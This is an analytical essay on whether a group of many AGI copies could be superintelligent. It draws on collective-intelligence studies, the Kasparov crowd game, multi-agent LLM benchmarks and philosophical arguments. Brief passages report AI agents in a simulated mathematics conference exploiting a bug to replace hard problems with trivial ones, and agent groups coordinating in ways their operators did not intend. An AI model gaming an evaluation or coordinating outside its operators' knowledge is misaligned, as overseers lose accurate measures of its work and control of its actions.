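Even at the highest of these figures, the members' average intelligence would account for only about a tenth of the variation between groups. Rowe and colleagues put the correlation between c and performance on a separate task at 0.26, which is also weak, and nearly all the data behind that figure came from Woolley and her co-authors.

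The largest analysis is more favourable to c. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies, with a total of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted c best, followed by their individual skill and the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, says collaboration was about twice as important as skill.

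Two of the researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, also wrote the 2010 paper, so this is not independent confirmation. The comparison with skill may also be a little unfair. Woolley explains in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* that the online platform for these tests records what each member does during the tasks. Collaboration includes the members' effort and how well they use each other's knowledge. A group that tries hard during a test will probably do well on it, so a measure of its effort has an advantage over a separate measure of each member's ability.

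Researchers also disagree about the details. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women, but did find one with conscientiousness. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now divide the trait into collective memory, attention and reasoning.

The ability of members matters more than these studies might suggest. They compared people within the ordinary human range, and averaging over three or four members removes much of the difference between groups. Three ten-year-olds would not design a better bridge than three engineers, even if they took turns fairly. The studies also ranked groups against other groups, so a group with a high c could still do worse than its best member would alone.

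Two groups of equally able AGIs could probably perform very differently if they were organised differently. If so, testing one copy would reveal little about what a hundred thousand copies could do together.

### Fifty thousand chess players against one

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, played an internet game against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on Black's moves, and they played whichever option got the most votes. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. This time Microsoft, which hosted the game, set up a bulletin board for discussion and recruited four strong teenage players to recommend moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

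Chess is hard to divide among many people, because they have to agree on one move and each move has to fit with the ones that follow, but they can divide the work of analysing possible continuations. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old and one of the four advisers, kept a tree of these continuations and updated it with suggestions and refutations from the bulletin board. This saved people from repeating each other's work and gave voters a detailed argument for the move she recommended. Much stronger players, including Russian grandmasters, began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes when the other three advisers agreed on a different move.

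Computer analysis later proved that the position after the 50th move was a draw with best play. The crowd made the decisive mistake on move 54. Three of the four advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but Krush and others on the bulletin board preferred a different move, and the voters chose it and lost. Trusting Krush had largely made the crowd a coherent player, but here it led them to the losing move. Some of the team blamed an email mix-up that kept Krush's advice from reaching voters in time on move 58, but by then no move could have saved the game.

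The game is only weak evidence about the effect of group size. A few dozen people seem to have done most of the serious analysis, some of them were grandmasters, and they used chess computers. Kasparov also consulted two other players and read the team's public discussion. Still, good organisation clearly made the crowd play far better than its typical member would have. On move 46, for instance, 9% of voters chose a losing blunder that all the advisers had warned against, but the majority outvoted them.

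The result is some evidence against the idea that enough ordinary minds will equal an exceptional one at a task like this. Fifty thousand people, with expert help and computers, nearly drew with the best player in the world but lost. A group of AGIs could do some of this much better. A hundred thousand copies could update Krush's tree within seconds, and every copy could read the parts it needed. But on move 54 the team needed people who saw the position differently from Krush, and a hundred thousand copies of her would probably have voted for her move.

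### More scientists and larger teams

Science is closer to the work that people imagine giving to a group of AGIs. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By that estimate, each researcher adds about one eighteenth as much to the rate of doubling as a researcher did then.

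An organisation that wants steady progress may therefore have to keep growing. Large research communities aren't necessarily ineffective, though. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and one now can add tens of billions, so today's researchers are doing something much harder.

Rising difficulty would slow both human companies and groups of AGIs, so it doesn't count against the claim that the AGIs would do better. It might even favour the AGIs, because an owner could add AGI researchers much faster than the chip industry could train people. But the extra researchers would help less if they all pursued the same ideas.

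Some evidence also suggests that large teams do a different kind of research from small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, compared papers, patents and software projects by how later work cited them. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it had built on, as if it had replaced that work. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

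Part of the explanation could be that large teams form to carry out established ideas, as when physicists build a detector to look for a particle that theorists have predicted. But differences in subject explained little of the pattern, and the same people tended to do less disruptive work when they moved to larger teams. Perhaps a large team has to choose a project that everyone can agree on.

The owner of a hundred thousand AGIs could get around this by dividing them into 20,000 teams of five and combining the teams once one found something worth developing. Human science already works roughly like this, but human teams start from different training, hunches and obsessions, whereas teams of copies might produce 20,000 versions of the same proposal.

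### How good is the comparison with organisations?

A group of AGIs would differ from a human organisation in several ways, some of which would make it more capable and some less.

| Difference | Which group it helps | What could reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|
| People speak and write slowly | AGIs | Copies still have to choose what to read |
| People have competing interests | AGIs, if the copies share a goal | Copies with separate tasks or budgets might compete too |
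| Knowledge disappears when people leave | AGIs | Organisations keep some of it in documents and routines |
| New members need years of education | AGIs | Running more copies still takes hardware |
| People have led different lives and have different skills | Humans | Developers might train AGIs to be more varied |
| People tend to notice different mistakes | Humans | Copies could check work with different tools and evidence |

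Faster communication is probably the clearest advantage for AGIs. Genewein and colleagues observe that human culture passes through "low bandwidth bottlenecks", so people compress what they know into words and others reconstruct it imperfectly. They think the culture of advanced AIs could eventually evolve much faster than ours. But communication can also hurt a group. According to Woolley, brainstorming groups do best when members work fairly independently, because the aim is the widest possible range of ideas. If a hundred thousand AGIs read each other's first thoughts within seconds, they might settle on one approach too early.

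Copies that shared a goal would avoid some office politics, and none would hide bad news to protect its career. But an employee who disagrees with a company's aims may be the one who reports a dangerous product. If every copy had the same faulty goal, none would object to it.

Variety is the main advantage of human groups, but more of it isn't always better. Woolley describes research in which groups with a moderate mix of thinking styles had the highest collective intelligence. Groups with too little variety lacked some of the abilities they needed, and groups with a great deal had trouble agreeing on how to do the task. A group of identical AGI copies would have too little variety. AGIs might be better than people at explaining their ideas to colleagues who think differently, so the best group of AGIs could be more varied than the best human team.

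How much these differences matter depends on the work. Woolley distinguishes work that members do separately and then pool, work that each member hands on to the next, and work in which everyone's contribution depends on everyone else's. AGIs should do well at the first two, where speed and perfect records are most useful. A human organisation has more of an advantage when a problem requires people to combine different kinds of knowledge. A hospital can treat a complicated case because its surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses know different things. AGIs that were each top experts at everything would already have all those skills, but copies that only match the median person at many tasks might lack some of them, and faster communication would not provide the missing skills.

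## What have groups of AI agents achieved so far?

Developers already run AI agents in groups of a handful to ten thousand. Most of these agents fall short of AGI by most definitions, but groups of them are easier to study than human organisations because an experimenter can keep the members exactly the same and change only their number or how they work together.

### What should a group have to beat?

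A group of agents often outperforms one agent because it uses more computation. Suppose one agent solves 40% of a set of problems, and ten agents working together solve 60% but use about ten times as much computation. One agent might also have solved 60% if it had thought ten times as long or tried each problem ten times. Showing that the organisation helped requires comparing the group with one agent given the same total computation, and the group has to do better.

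*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares using a fixed budget to "scale up" one agent with using it to "scale out" across many. The better choice depends largely on how much a single agent improves with more computation. Dividing the budget among several agents sacrifices a lot if doubling one agent's thinking time would raise its score from 40% to 60%, but little if it would raise the score only to 41%.

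Researchers often give the single agent its extra computation by running the model several times on the same question and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. They class this as a single-agent method because the runs never communicate. But copies voting on an answer are also a group, although a very loosely organised one. So when self-consistency beats a team whose members talk to each other, the result is evidence against having agents communicate, not against using many copies.

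The equal-computation test is also stricter than the practical claim about AGIs requires. A company that outdid every human organisation by using an enormous amount of computation would satisfy the practical claim even if it failed the test. Failing would only mean that one AGI could have produced the same result given more time.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave six sets of tasks to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group, with no more than four agents in any of them:

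- In an independent group, each agent did the task separately, and a final step joined their answers together without comparing them.
- In a managed group, one agent handed out work and checked the results.
- In a debating group, the agents discussed the task as equals until they agreed.
- In a mixed group, there was a manager, but the workers could also contact each other.

To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave a group and a single agent the same limit on total steps, so each member of a group had fewer. The table shows average success rates.

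| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of group | How that group worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Managed |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Debating |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | Debating |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | Mixed |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Mixed |

Working in a group made performance 0.3% worse on average across all the tasks and all four kinds of group. Individual results ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis to a 70% decline on planning, where independent groups succeeded 17% of the time.

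The financial tasks split easily into separate parts. A single agent researching a merger would search the news, then the company's filings, and run out of steps before it had researched enough. In a managed group, one agent studied regulatory news, another read the filings, a third looked at the effect on operations, and the manager combined their findings.

The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A managed group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were a waste of effort, because looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

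Some of this loss was due to bad management, since a sensible manager would have given the whole job to one agent. An AGI manager probably would do that, and the group would then do as well as a single agent, but no better.

Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. But single agents completed 63% of the office tasks, and debating groups still did slightly better. The statistical model behind the threshold explained only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and two of the six task sets contained just 20 tasks each. The threshold also does not limit what AGIs could gain from working together. An AGI might do all of these tasks easily on its own, but its owner would assemble a group for harder tasks, which a single AGI would usually fail.

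The gain on financial analysis doesn't quite meet the equal-computation standard. Messages between agents use tokens even when the number of steps is fixed, and managed groups used nearly four times as many tokens overall as a single agent. Some of the improvement from 35% to 63% may therefore have come from extra computation. The losses on planning are harder to explain this way, since the groups generally used more tokens there too.

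### Reasoning on an equal budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched the computation more closely by giving single agents and groups the same number of tokens to think with. They tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts, such as where the director of a certain film went to school. A single agent did as well as the groups or better. Tran and Kiela conclude that many of the advantages other researchers have reported for groups came from uncounted computation or from single agents' trouble with long inputs.

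Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this, based on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a message can't add information about its source. If one agent reads a long contract and sends a summary to a second, the second can learn only what the summary preserves. An agent that reads the whole contract loses nothing. But this assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, and current models overlook things in long documents. Tran and Kiela predict that groups will become competitive when a single agent overlooks things in this way.

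*PACE* (2026), a review of comparisons like these, reports that Tran and Kiela's groups beat a single agent by an average of 7.7 percentage points when the limit was 100 thinking tokens, which cut the single agent off in the middle of its reasoning. With 500 tokens or more, the single agent led by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

*PACE* finds that, across 360 published comparisons, groups of agents that communicated scored an average of 5.1 points lower than methods such as self-consistency and beat them only 24% of the time. Across 358 comparisons, the groups also scored an average of 3.2 points lower than a single agent that answered once. But one study supplied 180 of those 358 comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 1 point when every study counts equally. It seems safer to conclude that communication brought no reliable benefit than that it did serious harm.

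Automated tuning doesn't seem to change this. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes an automatic search for better versions of a single agent and of a team that included a planner and an executor, without changing the underlying model. With the same number of calls to the model, the search raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 percentage points and the team's by 11.2, a difference that could easily be chance. When the team had two to three times as much computation as the single agent, both had a success rate of 73.9%.

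### Where groups do better

Some recent studies have found an advantage for groups. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares self-consistency with two methods that let agents read each other's answers to hard multiple-choice questions. Debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency with a similar amount of computation. A "mixture of agents", in which later agents combine the answers of earlier ones, scored 2.7 points higher. *PACE* cautions that the match in computation was approximate, and the gains are small enough for that to matter. The 2026 study also found that a single agent that kept revising its answer did worse than one that answered once, even though revising took more computation. Criticism from a second agent may therefore help more than having the first agent review its own answer.

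A group can also share partial results. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with proofs that they work. The system breaks a problem into smaller goals, and its agents share what they learn as they work on them. With GPT-5, a group made about 1,200 calls to the model before starting a second group from scratch became better than giving the first more computation. For agents that worked sequentially, starting again became better after about 22 calls. This suggests that a well-organised group can use a lot of computation before it gets stuck, though it doesn't show that a group would score higher than one agent given the same amount.

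The strongest claim comes from a September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. On some benchmarks, teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and only a team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. Programming and formal proofs are like this, because a computer can check whether a piece of the work is correct before anyone builds on it. For most of the reasoning questions that *PACE* covers, an agent probably has no way to test its answer.

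### Adding more agents

Few experiments have used more than about ten agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of different sizes built web applications. Token use per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Total token use rose throughout. These figures measure only token use, so they don't show whether the larger groups built better applications.

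According to Understanding AI, Anthropic tested larger groups of Claude Opus 5.5 and found that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30. But the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly sped up the work.

Genewein and colleagues cite several recent studies of this trade-off between finishing sooner and using more tokens in total. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated λ, the exponent that relates the number of researchers to the rate of progress, for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. His range is 0.5 to 0.7, according to Understanding AI. At those values, 100 agents would finish a job 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent but use 4 to 10 times as much computation.

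The most impressive result so far came from a much larger group of about 10,000 agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that they had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that the run took 88 hours. If Ord's range held for a group of that size, a single agent would have needed one to six years, assuming it could keep track of such a long project at all.

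It isn't clear that the group had to be so large. Noam Brown of OpenAI said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried it with fewer because running thousands of agents is so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model, saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." Brown works on multi-agent AI, so he had no obvious reason to play down its role. The result is therefore better evidence that a group of exceptional mathematicians can solve such a problem than that a group of average ones can.

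Naam, a futurist who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, thinks that adding agents increases speed much more than the ability to solve harder problems. He reads the larger experiments as showing that each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds no more points to a score than the previous one did. If going from one agent to ten added five points, going from ten to 100,000 would add at most 20 more.

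Naam's conclusion fits Anthropic's results, but he admits there is less data than he would like. Test scores are also an awkward measure of ability, because they can't go above 100%. A group that goes from 90% to 95% has gained only five points, but it has solved half of the remaining problems, which were probably the hardest. Naam's argument would be stronger if the same flattening appeared on problems with no maximum score, such as making a program run as fast as possible.

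### Rebuilding a database in four hours

Some of the largest projects by AI agents have been in software. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had groups of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then graded the result on millions of database queries with known answers, a test it had not told the agents about.

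Cursor ran the project with an older and a newer version of its coordinating software, using the same models and the same time limit. Both versions had planners, which divided up the work, and workers, which wrote the code. After four hours, the groups using the newer version passed between 73% and 85% of the test, compared with between 11% and 77% for those using the older version. All the groups using the newer version eventually reached 100%.

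The old software failed worst with the model Grok 4.5. In under two hours, the agents produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which two agents had made incompatible changes to the same file. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, had 7,771 conflicts. The group also ended up with three separate packages for handling database queries, apparently because some planners didn't know what others were doing. With the new software, the same model had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

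The members were equally capable both times, so this is good evidence that organisation matters, at least when a group is badly organised to begin with. But Cursor's engineers supplied most of the improvement:

- They told planners to make design decisions themselves, and never to let two parts of the group decide the same question.
- They built a new system for recording changes, and gave a neutral agent the job of settling conflicts.
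- They blocked changes to oversized files until another agent had split them up.
- They had agents write down design decisions in shared documents, so that planners would stop contradicting one another.

People had also written the manual, which specified what the program should do. A group of AGIs asked to invent a better database would have to decide that itself, and nobody could check its work against a list of known answers.

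The project doesn't show that a group beats a single agent either. Cursor ran two models alone for comparison but graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusion from them.

The cheapest groups also mixed different models. Using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565, while using the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to plan and a cheaper model to write the code cost $1,339 and produced work of similar quality. The owner of an AGI might likewise run a few hundred copies to direct a much larger number of simpler programs, instead of running a hundred thousand copies that were more capable than most of the work required.

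### How alike are different models?

Models from different companies make surprisingly similar mistakes, which may limit how much mixing them helps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the usual formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1, and a large crowd nearly five.

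This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation is shared bad luck. People's forecasts may also contain more random error than a model's, which lowers the correlation between them without making them more accurate. The human figures also come from earlier research, which used different questions.

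*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids some of these problems by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. The more accurate models may have agreed more partly because they tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right. But the finding suggests that AGIs from rival companies could make fewer mistakes than today's models and still have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

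The agents in today's groups are rarely deeply specialised, but Cursor tried to vary its reviewers. Some saw everything that a worker had done, some saw only the finished code, and some were different models. No reviewer caught everything, but Lin thinks that using several kinds together helped a lot to keep quality high. A mix of reviewers can catch a mistake that one of them misses because of what it was shown, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that all the models learned in training.

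### What would be different with AGIs?

AGIs should be better at working together than the agents in most of these experiments. Brown has said that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. The company now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and goals that they share. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so some of the losses they found may already be out of date. (Large groups of agents have also coordinated in ways that their operators did not intend, so better teamwork has its dangers.)

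Better memory could make groups less useful. Lin suspects that Cursor's groups succeed more because each agent has to keep track of only a small part of the project than because the agents work in parallel. This fits Tran and Kiela's finding that groups were most competitive with a single agent when that agent couldn't use its information properly. An AGI that could keep track of a whole project would have less need for other agents, except to finish sooner.

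For a large enough project, though, finishing sooner is essential. A single AGI running at the same speed would need 100,000 years to do the computation that 100,000 AGIs do in one year. Its owner could speed it up, but probably not by a factor of 100,000. Comparing a group with a single agent given equal computation therefore works well for tasks that one agent can finish, which nearly all the controlled experiments used, but poorly for running a drug company. A group doing that would mainly compete with human organisations, which these experiments did not include.

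Steps that have to happen in order, and mistakes that all the copies make, would limit a group of AGIs as they limit today's groups of AI agents.

Ord's estimate may be the most useful figure for comparing AGIs with human organisations. According to Understanding AI, he considers 0.5 to 0.7 closely in line with what economists have found for human teams. If so, today's agents already lose about as much as people do when they work in large numbers, and further training might reduce the loss. This somewhat supports the assumption that AGIs would coordinate at least as well as humans. But if they coordinated only equally well, a group of AGIs would need more, faster or better members to outdo a human organisation.

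## Is a large group a different kind of intelligence, or only more of it?

The experiments on AI agents mostly measure whether a group works faster or more reliably than one agent. A group could do very well by that measure and still never have certain ideas that a better mind would have. Many people who expect superintelligence to transform science seem to have in mind something like Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which would have such ideas but might not result from copying AGIs.

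### The chimpanzee argument

The best-known argument that numbers can't replace quality is about chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a version to one side of an imagined debate. The speaker imagines scientists using brain-computer interfaces to copy skills directly between chimpanzees, so that their knowledge could build up over time, and says "they'd probably still never understand linear algebra, even in a million years."

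These chimpanzees have most of the advantages that the argument for groups of AGIs relies on. They can share skills perfectly, they have plenty of time, and we can imagine as many of them as we like. If they still can't do algebra, the problem must be in their individual brains. A human brain has roughly four times as much cortex as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together can't do what a mathematician does. There may be physics that is as far beyond us as our physics is beyond chimpanzees. If so, a hundred thousand AGIs at our level would not discover it either.

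The argument is about ideas that no member of a group could think of, test, or recognise when shown them. Yudkowsky gives the number thirty-seven as an example of a concept that chimpanzees can't represent at all. The argument doesn't apply to ideas that a group merely reaches slowly. A group can find and check a proof with ten thousand steps, even if no member can keep the whole proof in mind, as long as each step makes sense to some member.

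A group could, however, have thoughts that none of its members understood, if each member did a small part of the calculation. Yudkowsky imagines a similar case with one person, an immortal who doesn't understand linear algebra but uses an endless paper tape to simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. The person still wouldn't understand linear algebra, but the calculations on the tape would amount to the thinking of somebody who did.

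Simulating a better mind by hand would be extremely slow. At Yudkowsky's crude figure of 10^16 operations a second for a human brain, one person doing one operation a second would need about 300 million years to simulate a second of human thought. A hundred thousand people who divided the work perfectly would need about 3,000 years. AGIs could use computers instead, but the bigger difficulty is that somebody would have to give them the program for the better mind, since adding more members to the group doesn't produce it.

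### A threshold that people have already crossed

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations. He calls the resulting difference in understanding and technology "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". If he is right, a smarter mind could be better than us at many things, but the gap between it and us wouldn't be like the gap between us and chimpanzees.

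Other species provide some support for this. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that draws on Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, points out that crows, elephants, dolphins and octopuses reached similar levels of intelligence despite being only distantly related. Humans far surpassed that level, though they are genetically very close to other primates. Culture is a natural explanation, since a person who had to rediscover everything alone would not get far. On this view, human intelligence has always been partly social, so a group of AGIs would be continuing what people have long done.

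Yudkowsky takes this reply seriously. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, landed on the Moon, but they are also far more numerous and can talk to one another. Crediting more of the achievement to numbers and language leaves less to credit to the individual brain. He still suspects that humanity may be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since we talk and write but can't hand over a complete skill or make thousands of "mutually telepathic Einsteins", as AIs might. However, going from no sharing to a little may have mattered more than going from a little to a lot would. The printing press is some evidence against that, because it came long after people had begun to share knowledge and still seems to have helped civilisation more than writing had.

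The chimpanzee argument is therefore less one-sided than it first appears. If language enabled groups of primates to do science, much better communication might give a group of AGIs abilities that human organisations can't match. The group would then differ in kind from a human organisation, even though its members didn't differ in kind from people.

But communication can't be the full explanation, because its benefits depend on what each member can do with what it receives. Deutsch (2019) argues that even imitation takes creativity, since someone who copies a new and complex action has to guess what it is for. He thinks our ancestors could do this and that no living ape except humans can. The telepathic chimpanzees fail for a similar reason, since none of them knows any algebra to pass on or could invent it.

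Yudkowsky is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical" that none remain. His example is a mind that could rewrite its own code to give itself suitable concepts for any new problem. An AGI might be able to do that, but it would then be changing itself as well as copying itself.

### Deutsch's universality

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, goes further than Vinding. He thinks no mind could have ideas that people are in principle unable to understand. His argument, which he explained to Patel in the interview *David Deutsch*, has roughly three steps.

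The brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. Hardware therefore limits only the speed and memory of our thinking, and technology can extend both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Deutsch argues that if an alien or an AGI had special hardware for some kind of insight that we lack, that hardware would have to be a kind of computer. A part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, for example, works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could calculate which signals to send, and a person fitted with it would then have the insight.

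In a passage that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes from one of his books, Deutsch rejects the comparison with a chimpanzee that can't understand quantum theory. People already extend their minds with tools, he says, and he quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." He doesn't claim that chimpanzees can do physics. He thinks that they lack the right program, and guesses that with intricate enough changes to its neurons an ape's brain could run a human mind. (He adds that doing this would be highly immoral.)

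If Deutsch is right, a mind that seemed qualitatively smarter than ours would only be faster or have more memory, so quality superintelligence would not be a separate form of superintelligence. A group of AGIs with enough time and storage could understand anything that mind understood. The chimpanzee argument would then not count against the claim that such a group could be superintelligent.

Patel objects that people already seem to differ in what they can understand. In an American literacy survey, 21% to 24% of adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's licence. He asks whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says the obstacle for such a large group must be software, including culture and what people want to learn. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it.

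Patel then points out that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores with a correlation of about 0.8, which is hard to explain by culture or choice. Deutsch suggests that adults may respond, without realising it, to some trait the twins share, and that this treatment affects their scores. This is possible, but he doesn't identify the trait, and heredity seems a simpler explanation. The correlation makes his claim about what is possible in principle less relevant to what people can do in practice, though it doesn't refute it.

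Yudkowsky's paper tape example is a more direct objection to Deutsch's argument. The person with the tape can run any program, which is all that computational universality requires, but still doesn't understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse would be universal in the same sense. So the fact that brains are universal computers doesn't show that people can understand everything. Deutsch's conclusion also requires human software to be universal, which his argument about hardware doesn't establish.

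A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* adds that no finite brain is universal. Limited memory restricts which theories a person can think about, so a difference in amount can become a difference in kind. Pencils and computers raise the limit, but they help most with ideas that people can work through in pieces. Even a very large notebook might not be enough for understanding an idea that would require considering ten thousand relationships at once.

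Even if Deutsch is right in principle, a theory that would take a person a million years to understand is impossible for that person to understand in practice. A hundred thousand AGIs could shorten the time only if they could divide the work of understanding it.

### Building the better mind, or becoming it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers the worry about quality differently, arguing that each of his three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A collective superintelligence might not be able to think of a certain theory itself, but it could build a quality superintelligence that could. The three forms therefore have the same "indirect reach", even if some can do things directly that others can't.

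This is probably true of a collective superintelligence, but saying that a group of AGIs would build a superintelligence is different from saying that the group would be one. Building a superintelligence wouldn't make the group superintelligent, just as training a genius doesn't make a university a genius. Otherwise, present-day humanity would count as superintelligent if we were eventually going to build a superintelligence.

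AGIs and chimpanzees do differ in their indirect reach, though. No number of chimpanzees could build a better mind, but AGIs might, even without understanding how it worked. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding, and developers already train neural networks that they can't fully explain.

The AGIs would still have to recognise which of their attempts were better, and Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem". Nobody yet has a practical way to measure general intelligence beyond the human level, and a group that optimises for a flawed test may get better only at passing it. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference found a bug that let them replace hard problems with trivial ones. The trick spread quickly, although some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott.

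Bostrom also suggests that if the members of a group became integrated enough, they might form a single mind. A mind can have ideas that none of its parts could have, just as a brain can do algebra but a single neuron can't. Yudkowsky stresses how much close connections matter. He estimates that the people who voted against Kasparov on a typical move had about 10^18 synapses between them, while Kasparov had about 10^14. But Kasparov's synapses had the advantage of working together directly, whereas theirs were "separated by gulfs of speech and argument".

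If AGIs could send each other whole states of mind instead of messages, their group might be more like one brain than like 5,000 voters. But connecting minds closely doesn't guarantee a better mind. For example, four chimpanzee brains wired together would have as much cortex as one human brain, but it wouldn't be organized in the right way.

Integration supports the original claim only if it leaves the copies themselves unchanged. If their owner just gives them better ways to communicate, the group is still a group of AGIs, and any new abilities come from how it is organised. If the owner has to retrain the copies to work as parts of a larger system, the result is a new AI made out of old ones, and the owner has not gone from AGI to superintelligence simply by adding computers.

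### The abstraction barrier

Human-level AGIs might share human limits, and AIs might also lack an ability that people have. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, called the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from text, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force, cell and price. The models are very good at absorbing and recombining these concepts, but they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones.

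The hypothesis rests on a philosophical argument that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because something that has experiences must first connect the physical world to symbols. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop (2026) summarises Lerchner's related argument that people who expect computation to produce consciousness confuse a physical process with an abstract description of it. Bishop says earlier writers anticipated much of this, including Alfred Korzybski, who distinguished a map from the territory it describes, and the philosopher John Searle.

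One can reject this philosophy and still think the barrier exists. Perhaps machines could form new concepts in principle, but models trained on human text are bad at it because their training mostly rewards using concepts already in that text.

#### A model from before Newton

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could arrive at general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

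It helps to look at the first step the model would have to take. Suppose its training text included Kepler's discovery that the square of a planet's year, T, is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, r. It also included a formula, which Christiaan Huygens had worked out before Newton published his theory, for the acceleration, a, of something moving in a circle. Then

T² = k × r³

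a = 4π² × r / T²

a = 4π² / (k × r²)

where k is a constant. The last line follows from the first two. It says that a planet's acceleration towards the Sun falls with the square of its distance, which is close to Newton's law of gravity for circular orbits. A model that could do algebra would get there in seconds.

The harder step was to connect this with objects falling on Earth, because somebody had to suspect that the Moon is falling in the same sense as a stone. The arithmetic is again easy. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are, so if the same law applies, its acceleration should be 1/3,600 of a falling stone's 9.8 metres per second squared, or about 0.0027. The Moon's actual acceleration matches this.

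This example supports both sides. Much of Newton's discovery looks like a recombination of things people already knew, which current models are good at. But it was important because of a new idea about what belonged together, and a model trained on books that treated the heavens and the Earth as separate might never compare them.

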